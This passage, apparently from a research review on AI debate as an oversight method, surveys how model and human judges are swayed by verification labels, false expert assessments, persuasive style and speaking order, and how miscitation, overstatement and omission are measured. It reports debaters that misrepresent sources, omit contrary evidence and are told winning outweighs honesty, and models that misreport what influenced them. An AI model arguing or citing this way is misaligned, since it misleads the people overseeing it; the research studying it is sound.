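Nobody appears to have repeated this test with models from 2025 or 2026, but several experiments have examined how newer judges respond to similar labels. In the closest one, *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four models to check answers that cited internet technical standards. Some answers cited a standard that a newer one had replaced. The judge saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents and had to work out that the cited one was obsolete.

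In some versions, the judge also saw a line from a record of which standards were still in force. The researchers deleted half the replacements from this record, so it wrongly listed 24 of the obsolete standards as current. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

| Judge | With the two documents only | With the incomplete record as well |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
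| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

All four judges did worse with the record, although they still had the documents that contradicted it. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded" did not help, even though that statement was true. The judges apparently inferred too much from it. A judge could make the same mistake with a verified mark, which shows only that a passage exists.

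Presenting the line as an unverified note, or warning that the record was incomplete, restored most of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, but Gemma recovered at most five of its 13 lost catches. These newer models do respond to warnings about reliability, but the warnings also brought back false alarms about standards still in force.

A judge that can inspect the evidence itself may still defer to a supposed expert. In one example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a model judge could inspect a database to check whether another AI system had copied it correctly. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows were there, but failed the system after reading a false assessment attributed to an expert. It gave a score of 0.70, compared with 0.99 without that assessment.

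Even citations with no quoted passage can affect models. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, attached the author, publication and year of a real or invented source to true and false claims, and measured how often seven models responded with false information. Invented citations raised the error rate on true claims by 3 to 22 percentage points. On false claims, they made three models more accurate and three less accurate, with no clear effect on the seventh.

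Those results don't show that quotations mislead judges, because the citations gave the models nothing to read and many were unrelated to the claim. The models were also answering prompts rather than judging a dispute. But the harm to true claims suggests that an irrelevant reference can reduce an honest debater's credibility as well as increase a dishonest one's.

### The same facts in a more persuasive style

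Liu and colleagues tested whether the style of an argument can change human verdicts when both sides must keep to the facts. In their debates about four detective stories, one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, both using facts from the same story. The judges saw only the debate, without verification marks.

Each debate had an opening, an argument and a rebuttal from each side. The researchers started with one ordinary debate per story and altered one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four ways:

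- In the anchoring versions, the debater kept returning to a fact from the opening and treated it as the standard for judging everything else.
- In the fallacy versions, the debater used faulty reasoning, such as misrepresenting the opponent's position or pretending that there were only two possible explanations.
- In the jargon versions, the debater described ordinary evidence in legal or technical language.
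- In the length versions, the debater wrote more and gave an additional reason for the accusation.

They altered each side in each of these ways twice, producing 64 altered debates, or 68 with the originals. They recruited 400 people online and kept 369 after excluding those who failed a check on the story or read too fast. Each person judged one debate and earned a small bonus for identifying the culprit.

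Altering one side's case moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The side that spoke first won 67% of the verdicts when the researchers had altered its case and 50% when they had altered its opponent's. The average effect is half of that difference.

| Alteration | Shift towards the altered side | 95% confidence interval |
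|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

No single type had a statistically significant effect, and because only 72 to 76 people judged each type, the differences between types could easily be chance. The length result is also the hardest to attribute to style, because the longer arguments contained extra facts that might reasonably persuade a judge.

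The side that spoke first won 71% of the ordinary debates, slightly more than when the researchers had altered its case. Only 72 people judged the ordinary debates, so the figure could be several points too high. The result still means that the evidence for an effect comes from comparing the two sets of altered debates, and there is no sign that altering the first speaker's case improved on the original.

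Two features of the experiment may have made the effect larger than it would be in other debates. The researchers kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the altered side and none away from it. The debates also left it very unclear who the culprit was, since even in the ordinary versions people chose correctly only about half the time. Style probably matters less when one side can quote a line that settles the question, as honest debaters often could in debates about the QuALITY stories.

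Liu and colleagues used debaters that had not been trained to persuade people. A model trained to win debates might find more effective techniques than the four in the experiment. If both debaters learned them, the effects might partly cancel out, but the researchers never altered both sides of the same debate.

In the experiment, presentation affected the verdict even when debaters had to keep to the facts. A citation requirement doesn't prevent this either, because it doesn't restrict how debaters argue from their quotations. Verification marks might reduce the effect by drawing attention to the evidence, but the experiment didn't include any.

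Few judges recognised what had influenced them. In the altered debates, 30% correctly identified the altered side and 11% also identified the type of alteration. Those who identified the side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other judges. Noticing a trick may help people resist it, but the researchers asked after the verdict, when people may have been readier to find fault with the side they had just rejected. Those who identified the altered side were no better at finding the culprit.

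### Speaking order

People were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap is much larger than the effect of the alterations, but it may not be due to speaking order. Liu and colleagues kept the same order in every version of a story, with the correct side first in two stories and second in the other two, and the second pair may have been harder.

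Other evidence on the effect of speaking order is mixed. Khan and colleagues randomised the order of the answers and found that it had little effect on people who had read a debate. But after reading a debate about a stolen school trophy, one of the stories in which the correct side spoke second, just 51% of the people who explained their verdict had chosen correctly. The story doesn't seem to have been hard, since 1,161 readers of the website where it first appeared voted the culprit guilty and 190 voted for the innocent suspect in the experiment. Speaking second may have hurt the correct side, or its arguments may have been weak. Showing each story's debate in both orders would settle the matter.

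### Physical evidence

Liu and colleagues also analysed the explanations that 242 people gave for their verdicts. People who mainly cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who cited something else, such as a suspect's opportunity or behaviour. The researchers suggest that directing judges towards certain kinds of evidence might help them.

However, this correlation seems to come mostly from the choice of stories. Nearly everyone who cited physical evidence had judged one of the two stories that people found easier. The table separates these.

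| Story | Right when citing physical evidence | Right when citing something else |
|---|---|---|
| A missing quarterback | 12 of 19 (63%) | 31 of 41 (76%) |
| A stolen diamond necklace | 29 of 34 (85%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| The other two stories together | 2 of 3 | 51 of 129 (40%) |

Within the two easier stories, the gap shrinks from 31 points to 16, and all of it comes from the necklace story. In the quarterback story, people who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest.

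In the necklace story, a judge's verdict could also determine the explanation they give. The culprit, Fiona Duncan, wore pointed heels that left marks in the carpet, while the evidence against the innocent Colonel Barrow was his large pockets and an opportunity to take the necklace. A judge who chose Fiona for any reason would probably mention the heel marks, because they were the main evidence against her. Telling judges to concentrate on physical evidence would help in this story but could hurt in one where the physical evidence points to the wrong person.

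Relying on physical evidence didn't protect people from the altered arguments. In the altered debates, people who cited physical evidence chose the altered side 69% of the time, compared with 62% for everyone who gave an explanation. This gives some reason to doubt judges who say they rely mostly on quotations. They may be right about which evidence they used but unaware of how a debater's presentation affected their reading of it.

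### What might help judges

Liu and colleagues propose asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide. They cite research on courts, where checklists and similar procedures have made different judges' decisions more consistent. But judges can agree and still be wrong, and nobody has tested whether such a checklist makes human judges of AI debates more accurate.

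In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), model judges had much more consistent preferences when they first wrote explicit criteria for a question and then applied them to each pair of answers. This too is evidence about consistency, not accuracy, since a judge could consistently apply a bad criterion.

Listing the evidence does not guarantee that a judge will use it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined cases where judges picked a side on a claim despite substantial evidence both ways and the option to decline to rule. When asked to list the evidence for and against each claim before ruling, the judges usually wrote down the evidence against their own verdict and then overrode it. Debate judges have to pick a side, so overriding some evidence isn't necessarily a mistake for them. But the result suggests that judges could fill in a checklist of evidence without letting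 it affect their verdict.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* instructs model judges to check whether specific evidence supports each claim and to evaluate the credibility of the sources. The same prompt describes the task as deciding which debater has the more convincing case, which might encourage a judge to reward style. The effect of the instructions about evidence is unknown without a comparison to a prompt that omits them. Khan and colleagues' test of their revised prompt is better evidence, but only for the claim that a prompt can make a model respect verification marks.

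Khan and colleagues found that model judges favoured longer arguments, so they limited the length. They also ran each model judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and averaged the results. Newer models still need to be run in both orders. Answer order affected some verdicts from the eight judges tested in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), although the more accurate judges tended to change their verdicts less often.

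Pooling verdicts helps when judges make different mistakes. It greatly improved the accuracy of Khan and colleagues' human judges, and taking the majority of several GPT-4-Turbo verdicts raised the model's accuracy in debates by 4 points. But pooling lowers accuracy when most judges make the same mistake. In Liu and colleagues' hardest story, about a missing briefcase, only 29% of the people who explained their verdict had chosen correctly. If five such people judged independently, their majority verdict would be right only about 15% of the time.

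## Measuring miscitation

A debater miscites when it invents a passage, alters one, takes one out of context, or cites one that doesn't support its claim. A string search finds some of these problems, but others need a reader to find them, so a miscitation rate means little unless one knows which kinds the researchers looked for.

### Six kinds of miscitation

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether the sailor Mara sabotaged a ship, and the story contains the sentence "The captain doubted that Mara had opened the valve." The table shows how a debater could miscite the story and what would catch the error.

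| Kind | What the debater does | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Quotes a diary entry that isn't in the story | Searching the corpus for the words, or a catalogue for the publication |
| Altered wording | Writes "The captain knew that Mara had opened the valve" | String matching, then a comparison with the closest real passage |
| Misleading cut | Quotes only "Mara had opened the valve" | Comparing the fragment with the text around it |
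| Passage without support | Cites the full sentence to show that Mara hated the captain | Rating whether the passage supports the claim |
| Overstated claim | Cites the full sentence to show that the captain had proof of her innocence | Rating the support for every part of the claim |
| Omission | Argues that Mara did it and never mentions the captain's doubt | Reading the rest of the story |

String matching catches only the diary entry and the altered sentence.

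*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested for misleading cuts in deep research systems, in which several AI agents search the web and write a long report with citations. A language model checked whether each source document, read as a whole, supported the entire snippet an agent had copied from it. In two systems, 3.8% and 6.4% of the snippets failed. This test should catch "Mara had opened the valve", because the story as a whole doesn't support it. But it would probably pass the fragment about Mr. Gorb's cleverness, because Corrigan could appreciate that cleverness even though he didn't believe Gorb.

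Overstatement also takes several forms. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, found four of them in answers to medical questions:

- An unsupported addition is a detail that the quotation doesn't contain. Claude Opus 5, for example, wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", and attached a quotation that recommended the aspirin but gave no starting date.
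- Strength inflation turns "should" into "must".
- Scope inflation extends a finding about one group, such as people with diabetes, to everyone.
- A causal upgrade presents an association as a cause.

No check on a speech alone can detect an omission, because every sentence in the speech may be accurate.

### Attribution, recall and precision

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) introduced a standard way for people to rate whether a source supports a statement. A statement is "attributable to identified sources" (AIS) if a reader of the source would accept it with the words "according to this source" in front. Annotators first decide whether they can understand the statement and, if so, whether the source supports everything in it. The first check matters for debates because annotators can't rate a sentence like "He did it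 that evening" without knowing who did what.

Human ratings are slow and expensive. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) replaces the annotators with an entailment model, which reads a premise and a hypothesis and outputs 1 if the premise implies the hypothesis and 0 otherwise. The paper's benchmark, ALCE, usually treats each sentence of an answer as a statement $s_i$ with a set of cited passages $C_i$. The model takes all those passages together as the premise and the statement as the hypothesis, and its output is written $\phi(C_i, s_i)$. If the statement has no citations, $\phi(C_i, s_i)$ is 0.

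Citation recall is the share of the $n$ statements that their citations fully support:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(C_i, s_i).$$

Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support. A citation $c$ counts only if its statement is fully supported and $c$ is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if

$$\phi(c, s_i) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \phi(C_i \setminus \{c\}, s_i) = 1,$$

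which means that the passage can't support the statement alone and the other passages can do so without it.

Suppose a debater accuses Mara in a speech with five claims and six citations.

| Claim | What the cited passages show | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara was alone in the engine room that night | The watch list gives only her name | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| She had quarrelled with the captain and threatened to leave the ship | One passage shows the quarrel, another the threat | Yes | 2 of 2 |
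| The fuel valve was open at dawn | The cook finds it open at dawn | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Mara opened it | She explains how the valve works | No | 0 of 1 |
| The whole crew suspected her | The navigator suspects her | No | 0 of 1 |

Recall is 3/5 (60%), and precision is 4/6 (about 67%). The passages about the quarrel and the threat both count, although neither supports the whole claim alone, because removing either would leave half of it unsupported.

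A single word can change these scores a lot. If the debater had written that Mara twice threatened to leave, and the passage showed only one threat, the whole claim would fail and both its citations would stop counting. Recall would fall to 2/5 and precision would halve to 2/6.

The precision rule also treats some reasonable citations as irrelevant. *ALiiCE* (2024) gives an example in which one passage supports a whole sentence and another supports only part of it. ALCE marks the second passage as redundant, although a reader might welcome it as confirmation. *ALiiCE* avoids this by splitting sentences into smaller claims and scoring each one separately.

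Both measures also give every claim the same weight, which is a bigger problem for a debate. "Mara opened it" is the only claim in the speech that answers the question, and it has no support. A judge who knew only that 60% of the claims were supported might think the case was fairly strong.

Gao and colleagues found that a system could achieve almost perfect citation scores by copying the top search result and citing it as the source. A debater who only copied passages would also score almost perfectly, whichever answer it defended. ALCE penalises copying through separate measures of fluency and correctness, but a debate has no such safeguard unless somebody already knows the right answer.

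### Support without reliance

A model can cite a passage that supports its claim without having used that passage to produce the claim. For example, it might answer from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a document that happens to contain the same fact. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. They reserve the term "citation faithfulness" for citations that both support a statement and helped cause the model to make it.

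A citation looks the same whether or not the model relied on the cited document, so tests of reliance change what the model reads. Wallat and colleagues propose two such tests. In the first, altering the relevant facts in a cited document should lead the model to change its statement or use other evidence. In the second, adding irrelevant documents should not change what the model cites, as long as its answer stays the same.

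They ran a version of the second test on Command R+, a model trained to answer questions from retrieved documents. They took short phrases for which the model had given a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of other documents, and asked the questions again. When the model repeated its earlier statement, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

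These results show that Command R+ often cited a document just because it contained the right words. They are weaker evidence that the answers came from memory, since a model that read its sources carelessly could make the same mistake. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that settling this would require examining the model's internal states.

Removing information tests reliance more directly. In *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026), models answered questions that came with a user's suggested answer, and had to end by naming any information they had relied on. The researchers asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model adopted it when it was present but gave the same answer at most once in the four tries without it.

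Eleven leading models were poor at reporting this influence. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential suggestions they acknowledged and the share of other suggestions they correctly left out, ranged from 50% to 66%. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.5 acknowledged 55% of the influential suggestions but also credited 23% of those that made no difference. Nine of the eleven acknowledged less than a third of the influential ones. These figures cover only users' suggestions, so the models might be better at reporting their reliance on documents. Training raised one small open model's balanced accuracy from 49% to 86%.

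Reliance matters less in a debate because the experimenters assign each debater its answer. If they removed a passage from the story, the debater would still defend the same answer using the remaining text. This is true of honest and dishonest debaters alike, so a test of reliance can't tell them apart. The judge needs to know whether each passage supports the claim attached to it and whether the debater chose its passages fairly.

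Looking for evidence after making a claim can still make support worse. When Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer from memory and then attached the best-matching passage to each statement, citation recall was 27%, compared with 74% when the model read passages before answering. A debater has at least read the story, so it can choose claims that the text supports.

Reliance matters again when a model chooses its own answer, as in open consultancy. When a user suggests an answer, the model's agreement is some evidence that the answer is right if the model would have given it anyway, but no evidence if the model is only repeating the suggestion.

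### Quotation counts inside debates

Khan and colleagues counted the quotations in debates on 400 questions, with each debater arguing against a copy of itself. They sorted the quotations into verified, unverified and untagged, and compared the counts with each debater's Elo rating, a measure of strength borrowed from chess that they calculated from a tournament judged by models. When both debaters chose the best of 16 drafts, GPT-4-Turbo was rated 201 points above GPT-3.5-Turbo, which corresponds to winning about 76% of debates between them.

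Stronger debaters generally quoted more accurately. GPT-4-Turbo had a notably lower proportion of unverified quotations than Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Claude debaters quoted most often, but their quotations were shorter. Weaker debaters repeated themselves more and produced more quotations that had little or nothing in common with the story. Within each model family, debaters that wrote several drafts or revised their arguments used more verified quotations than those that didn't.

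The counts don't show that accurate quotation made these debaters stronger. Selection favoured drafts with verified quotations, so choosing from more drafts would raise the number of verified quotations even if those quotations were no better as evidence.

The count of fake quotations is probably too low. The rule for identifying them would miss any invented sentence that contained a common phrase from the story, and any short fabrication, such as "Mara confessed to the captain."

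Khan and colleagues didn't measure how often verified quotations supported the debaters' claims. Their counts therefore cover invented and altered quotations but not misleadingly cut quotations, irrelevant passages or overstatement. The best evidence on how often models make the last three mistakes comes from outside debate.

### Miscitation rates in 2025 and 2026

The best-known figures for invented citations are now out of date. *HALLMARK* (2026) describes a study in which Walters and Wilder checked 636 citations from short literature reviews written by early versions of ChatGPT. They found that GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its citations and GPT-4 had fabricated 18%.

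Newer models still invent many references in some settings. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports fabrication rates between 10.2% and 98.4%, and a rate of 35.3% for the five models first released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, but it answered only about half the time, so roughly a fifth of the references it gave were fabricated.

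Newer models don't always invent fewer citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), eight generations of ChatGPT models wrote legal documents from the same 92 prompts. The share of invented citations fell from around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

Models almost never invent citations when they have real sources to choose from. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), nine models picked references from a list of records, and at most 1.2% of any model's citations were missing from the list. A debate over a fixed text is closer to this setting, and string matching would catch most of what models still invent.

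Real sources often fail to support the claims attached to them. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) covers 4,863 citations by AI agents working on biomedical research questions. Only 0.7% of the identifiers were invented, but 15.9% of the real citations pointed to a paper that didn't support the claim. One model produced most of the citations, and giving each model equal weight raises the 15.9% to about 30%.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment is the closest to a debate with a citation requirement, because the models had to support every claim with exact words from a fixed corpus. Fourteen models answered 222 questions using sections of four medical guidelines. A program checked whether each quotation appeared in the cited section. Unlike the program in the debates over stories, it accepted quotations with an ellipsis in the middle. A model judge then saw only the question, the claim and its verified quotations,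 and decided whether the quotations supported all, part or none of the claim. The table shows results for six of the models.

| Model | Claims with a verified quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Fully supported after adding missing quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
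| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most of the models could quote exactly, but many of their quotations supported only part of the claim. Of Claude Opus 5's 645 claims with a verified quotation, two had no support from their quotations and 399 had only partial support. Unsupported additions accounted for 87% of its shortfalls. Its sentences tended to be longer than GPT-5.4's, so it had more to support, but it also did worse than GPT-5.4 when Zhang and colleagues compared sentences of similar length.

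Most of the missing evidence was in the guidelines. For the last column, a model searched the sections that the answering model had read for quotations that would complete the support. Many of the added details were therefore true to the source, but the answering model had not quoted the words that supported them.

A doctor with access to the guideline can look those words up, but a debate judge in the hidden-passage setting can't, and so can't tell an accurate detail without a quotation from an invented one. Instructions can reduce the problem, since most models did better when the prompt explicitly required quotations to support every point of a claim.

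Models have more trouble when they have to find their own sources. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents that searched the web and wrote reports with citations. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the specific facts they were cited for. Support fell with more searching. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

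GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support in Zhang and colleagues' test, at 78%, and the lowest of those 11 models in Onweller and colleagues' test, at 39%. Different tasks probably explain much of that gap, but the teams also scored citations differently. Zhang and colleagues applied a citation only to the nearest claim before it, while Onweller and colleagues applied one at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so the source had to support more.

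Other benchmarks produce higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The rates in these studies are poor estimates of how often a debater would miscite a short story. The more useful finding across them is that models given real sources rarely invent a citation but often claim more than the cited passage shows.

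### How reliable the raters are

Somebody has to decide whether each passage supports its claim, and people don't always agree. Researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Two members of the research team rated 70 of Zhang and colleagues' cases, and the kappa between them was 0.85. The model judge's agreement with each of them was similar, at 0.86 and 0.81. This is encouraging, though the two raters may have shared an understanding of the categories that outsiders wouldn't have. Two other model judges agreed less with the main one, at 0.79 and 0.65.

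Agreement was lower on the harder task set by Hirsch and colleagues, choosing between six labels for a sentence in a long report. Pairs of graduate students had a kappa of 0.71. The automatic method matched the final human label for 76% of sentences, but the sample was only 50 sentences, so the true figure could easily be 12 points higher or lower. ALCE's older entailment model agreed with people on 85.1% of judgements about recall and 77.6% of those about precision. *ALiiCE* points out that the model can fail when the cited passages are too long for it to process together.

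An error rate of 15% can hide real differences between debaters. Suppose a rater is right 85% of the time, both when a claim is supported and when it isn't. If a debater supports 90% of its claims, the rater will report

$$0.90 \times 0.85 + 0.10 \times 0.15 = 78\%.$$

A debater that supports 60% of its claims will score 57%, so the measured gap between the two debaters is 21 points instead of 30. Errors that depend on a debater's style could be worse, because they could put the wrong debater ahead.

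One possible remedy is to have several models discuss each case. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tested this in August 2026 with three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat. Ji told one to look for missing support, one to defend the claim and one to act as a subject expert. All three read the same claim and evidence, gave a verdict, read each other's arguments and gave a second verdict. Fixed rules, mainly a majority vote, then produced the final decision. The table compares this panel with a single GPT-5 mini on six benchmarks, each with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims.

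| Benchmark | What the rater checks | Single model | Panel | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | Wikipedia claims after small edits | 76.8% | 85.3% | +8.5 |
| Composed | Four Wikipedia claims joined together | 48.5% | 50.5% | +2.0 |
| RAGTruth | Text generated from retrieved documents | 63.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 (unclear) |
| HaluEval | Answers to questions | 82.4% | 82.9% | +0.5 (unclear) |
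| WiCE | Detailed Wikipedia claims | 82.8% | 80.9% | −2.0 (unclear) |
| SciFact | Scientific claims | 81.3% | 76.9% | −4.4 |

Three of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The others don't isolate the effect of discussion, because the panel and the single rater used different models. When Ji replaced GPT-5 mini with a reasoning model on three of the benchmarks, the panel's gain on VitaminC turned into a small loss. A fair test would compare the panel with one copy of GPT-5.5 Chat.

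The panel's second-round arguments usually repeated points from the first. The copies also tended to make the same mistakes, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.93 for the errors of the defender and the expert. When a copy was at least 90% confident, it was right only about 58% of the time. Ji concludes that discussion mostly changed how willing the panel was to accept claims in general, which helped on some benchmarks and hurt on others.

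Results on the Composed benchmark suggest that rating whole speeches at once may be unreliable. A joined claim counts as supported only if the evidence supports all four parts, and the panel recognised 3.8% of the joined claims that met this standard. The panel's accuracy was 50.5%, about what a rater would get by rejecting everything. Rating each claim separately should work better, since the panel's accuracy was about 81% on WiCE, the source of the individual claims.

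Rewriting the panel's instructions didn't eliminate its errors. The panel misjudged 49 of 120 test cases under all eight versions, and in 40 of those it rejected a claim that the evidence supported. A rater with this tendency would overestimate how often debaters miscite.

Ji's panel differs from the debates that Khan and colleagues studied. Nobody assigned the copies opposing answers, and they had all read the same few passages, so their discussion couldn't reveal a missing one. In the debates, an opponent who has read the story hidden from the judge can point out a passage the judge is missing.

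### A proposed measure of omission

None of these measures counts the contrary passages that a debater leaves out. The following measure is a proposal, and nobody has tested it.

Before the debate, several people read the whole story and list the distinct points that count against each answer, along with the passage that shows each point most clearly. Other people, who haven't read the story, see the question, the two answers and one of these passages at a time. The amount by which a passage changes their confidence becomes the weight $w_p$ of that point. After the debate, a rater sets $r_p$ to 1 if the transcript contains the point, as a quotation or an accurate description, and to 0 if it doesn't. Then

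$$\text{omission} = 1 - \frac{\sum_p w_p r_p}{\sum_p w_p}.$$

A score of 0 means that all the contrary evidence reached the judge, and a score of 1 means that none of it did.

In the consultancy about Haron Gorka, for example, the consultant argued that Gorka was using a fake name and left out the line about his home near Canopus. Suppose readers find three points against this claim, with a weight of 3 for the Canopus line and 1 for each of the others. A consultant who mentions only one of the minor points gets an omission score of $1 - 1/5 = 0.8$. If an opponent then quotes the Canopus line, the score for the whole transcript falls to $1 - 4/5 = 0.2$.

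The score for one debater's speeches measures how candid that debater was, but a score for the whole transcript should be more informative about the verdict because it includes what the opponent revealed.

The measure would need adjustments. A debater with 150 words can't mention everything, so researchers should compare its score with the lowest score possible within that limit. Some passages matter only in combination, so rating them one at a time would give them too little weight. Readers will also disagree about what belongs on the list, so two groups should make lists independently and report how much the lists overlap.

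A model could do some of the searching. Zhang and colleagues used one to look for passages that would complete the support for a claim, and a model could look for passages that count against a claim in the same way. People would still have to check the results, since a model that missed a contrary passage would make a debater look more candid than it was.

Researchers could apply the measure to existing debates, including those that judges got right, to test whether judges go wrong more often when contrary evidence is missing.

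## Debates that cite published sources

A debater can quote a published study accurately and fairly, and the study can still be wrong, out of date or contradicted by a better one. The judge therefore also has to decide whether to believe the source, which string matching can't determine. Debates about a novel's plot don't have this problem, because the novel is the final authority on what happens in it. To show that Eddie explains isotopes in the evening in *Atom Mystery*, a debater only needs to quote enough of the scene.

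### Sources that disagree

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) had language models debate statements about COVID-19 using sources from the web. One statement was that men often have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure to the virus. The debater defending it cited a British blood service, which had found plasma rich in antibodies in 43% of male donors and 29% of female donors. The opponent cited the Institut Pasteur, which had found that neutralising antibodies decline faster in men.

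Both findings can be true, because one is about how many antibodies people produce and the other is about how long the antibodies last. The human judge started 53% confident that the statement was false and finished 78% confident that it was true, explaining that the opponent had tried to change the subject. The official answer was "false", so the judge's verdict counted as a mistake. But the opponent had conceded that men may produce more antibodies at first, so the official answer is open to dispute.

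Debaters can disagree even when they cite the same sources. In another debate, about whether children have a significantly high risk of complications, both sides cited the same pages from the Mayo Clinic and the Cleveland Clinic. One side used the Cleveland Clinic's page to show that children with certain conditions are at higher risk, and the other used it to show that most children recover quickly. They disagreed about what "significantly high" means, and more quotations would not have resolved that.

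The amount of source material also matters. A debater can read a whole short story and truthfully report that it never mentions bounty hunters. But nobody can read everything published about COVID-19, so a debater depends on a search, and "no study shows this" may only mean that the search missed one. When neither side produces a contrary study, the judge can't tell whether the debaters hid one, failed to find one, or had none to find.

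Judges may also decide which sources to trust based on opinions they already hold, which is more likely in a debate about vaccines than in one about Mr. Gorb's home planet. A source's appearance is a poor guide to its reliability. Erik Nisbet, a communications expert quoted in Science News' *Spotting climate misinformation with AI requires expertly trained models*, says that climate misinformation is often "cloaked in false or misleading scientific information".

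### Debating COVID-19 with a pool of sources

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States about COVID-19 and chose 68 of them as judges. Half had mainstream scientific views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks don't work.

Each judge read a claim, called it true or false, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then went through three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, wrote a question or comment after each round, and gave a second verdict. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. The researchers collected 448 sessions under each protocol, balanced between true and false claims.

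Each claim had its own pool of sources. The pools drew on the top 15 results of a Google search and were meant to include reliable sources that supported the true version of the claim and misinformation that supported the false one. Reliable sources were easy to find, but finding misinformation often required a targeted search of unreliable sites or a look at lower-ranked results. The pools therefore gave the wrong side more material than an ordinary search would have.

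Search results show only a short extract from each page, so the researchers had GPT-4o expand the extracts to give the debaters enough to cite. They say they took care that the expanded text reflected the original, but the debaters were still reading a model's version of the source. A debater could copy that text word for word and still attribute to an article something it doesn't contain.

### What counted as a citation

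Debaters were told to put key evidence between tags and link to its source. They were also told that they could lose marks for misrepresenting evidence, but that winning mattered more than "absolute honesty". Judges did not have access to the sources.

Rahman and colleagues don't describe any program that compared the tagged words with the source. In one set of instructions for model judges, "verified" means only that a piece of evidence has both tagged text and a link. Under the matching instructions, debaters were to make their points in their own words and tag five to ten words at a time. A verified mark in the QuALITY debates was a much stronger guarantee, because it meant that a program had found the words in the story.

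A linked source may not support the argument that cites it, as a consultancy from the same experiment shows. The claim was that air conditioning had been shown to carry droplets containing the coronavirus, and the official answer was "true". The consultant had to argue that it was false, and cited a study of a restaurant in Guangzhou. By the consultant's own account, the study suggested that air conditioning may have helped droplets spread. The consultant blamed the direction of the airflow instead, and argued that air conditioning wasn't a primary route of transmission, although the claim didn't depend on its being one.

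The judge began 75% confident that the claim was true and ended 100% confident that it was false. The link led to a real study, but the study counted against the consultant's answer, which an opponent could have pointed out in one sentence.

### Accuracy among mainstream and sceptical judges

Human judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The abstract published at the NeurIPS conference reports an advantage of 4 to 10 percentage points across COVID-19 and climate claims. On COVID-19, the advantage was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 points for sceptics. The two groups judged similar numbers of claims, so the average advantage was about 10 points. Accuracy after debates was 70.1%, which implies about 60% after consultancies. The figures differ between versions of the paper, one of which reports a gain of 6.9 points.

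It isn't clear that debate helped one group more than the other. The difference was not significant in a statistical model that allowed for repeated judgements by the same person (p = 0.13).

The order of the experiment may have made debate look more effective than it is. All 68 judges did consultancies first, about seven each. Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debates therefore had more practised and probably better judges.

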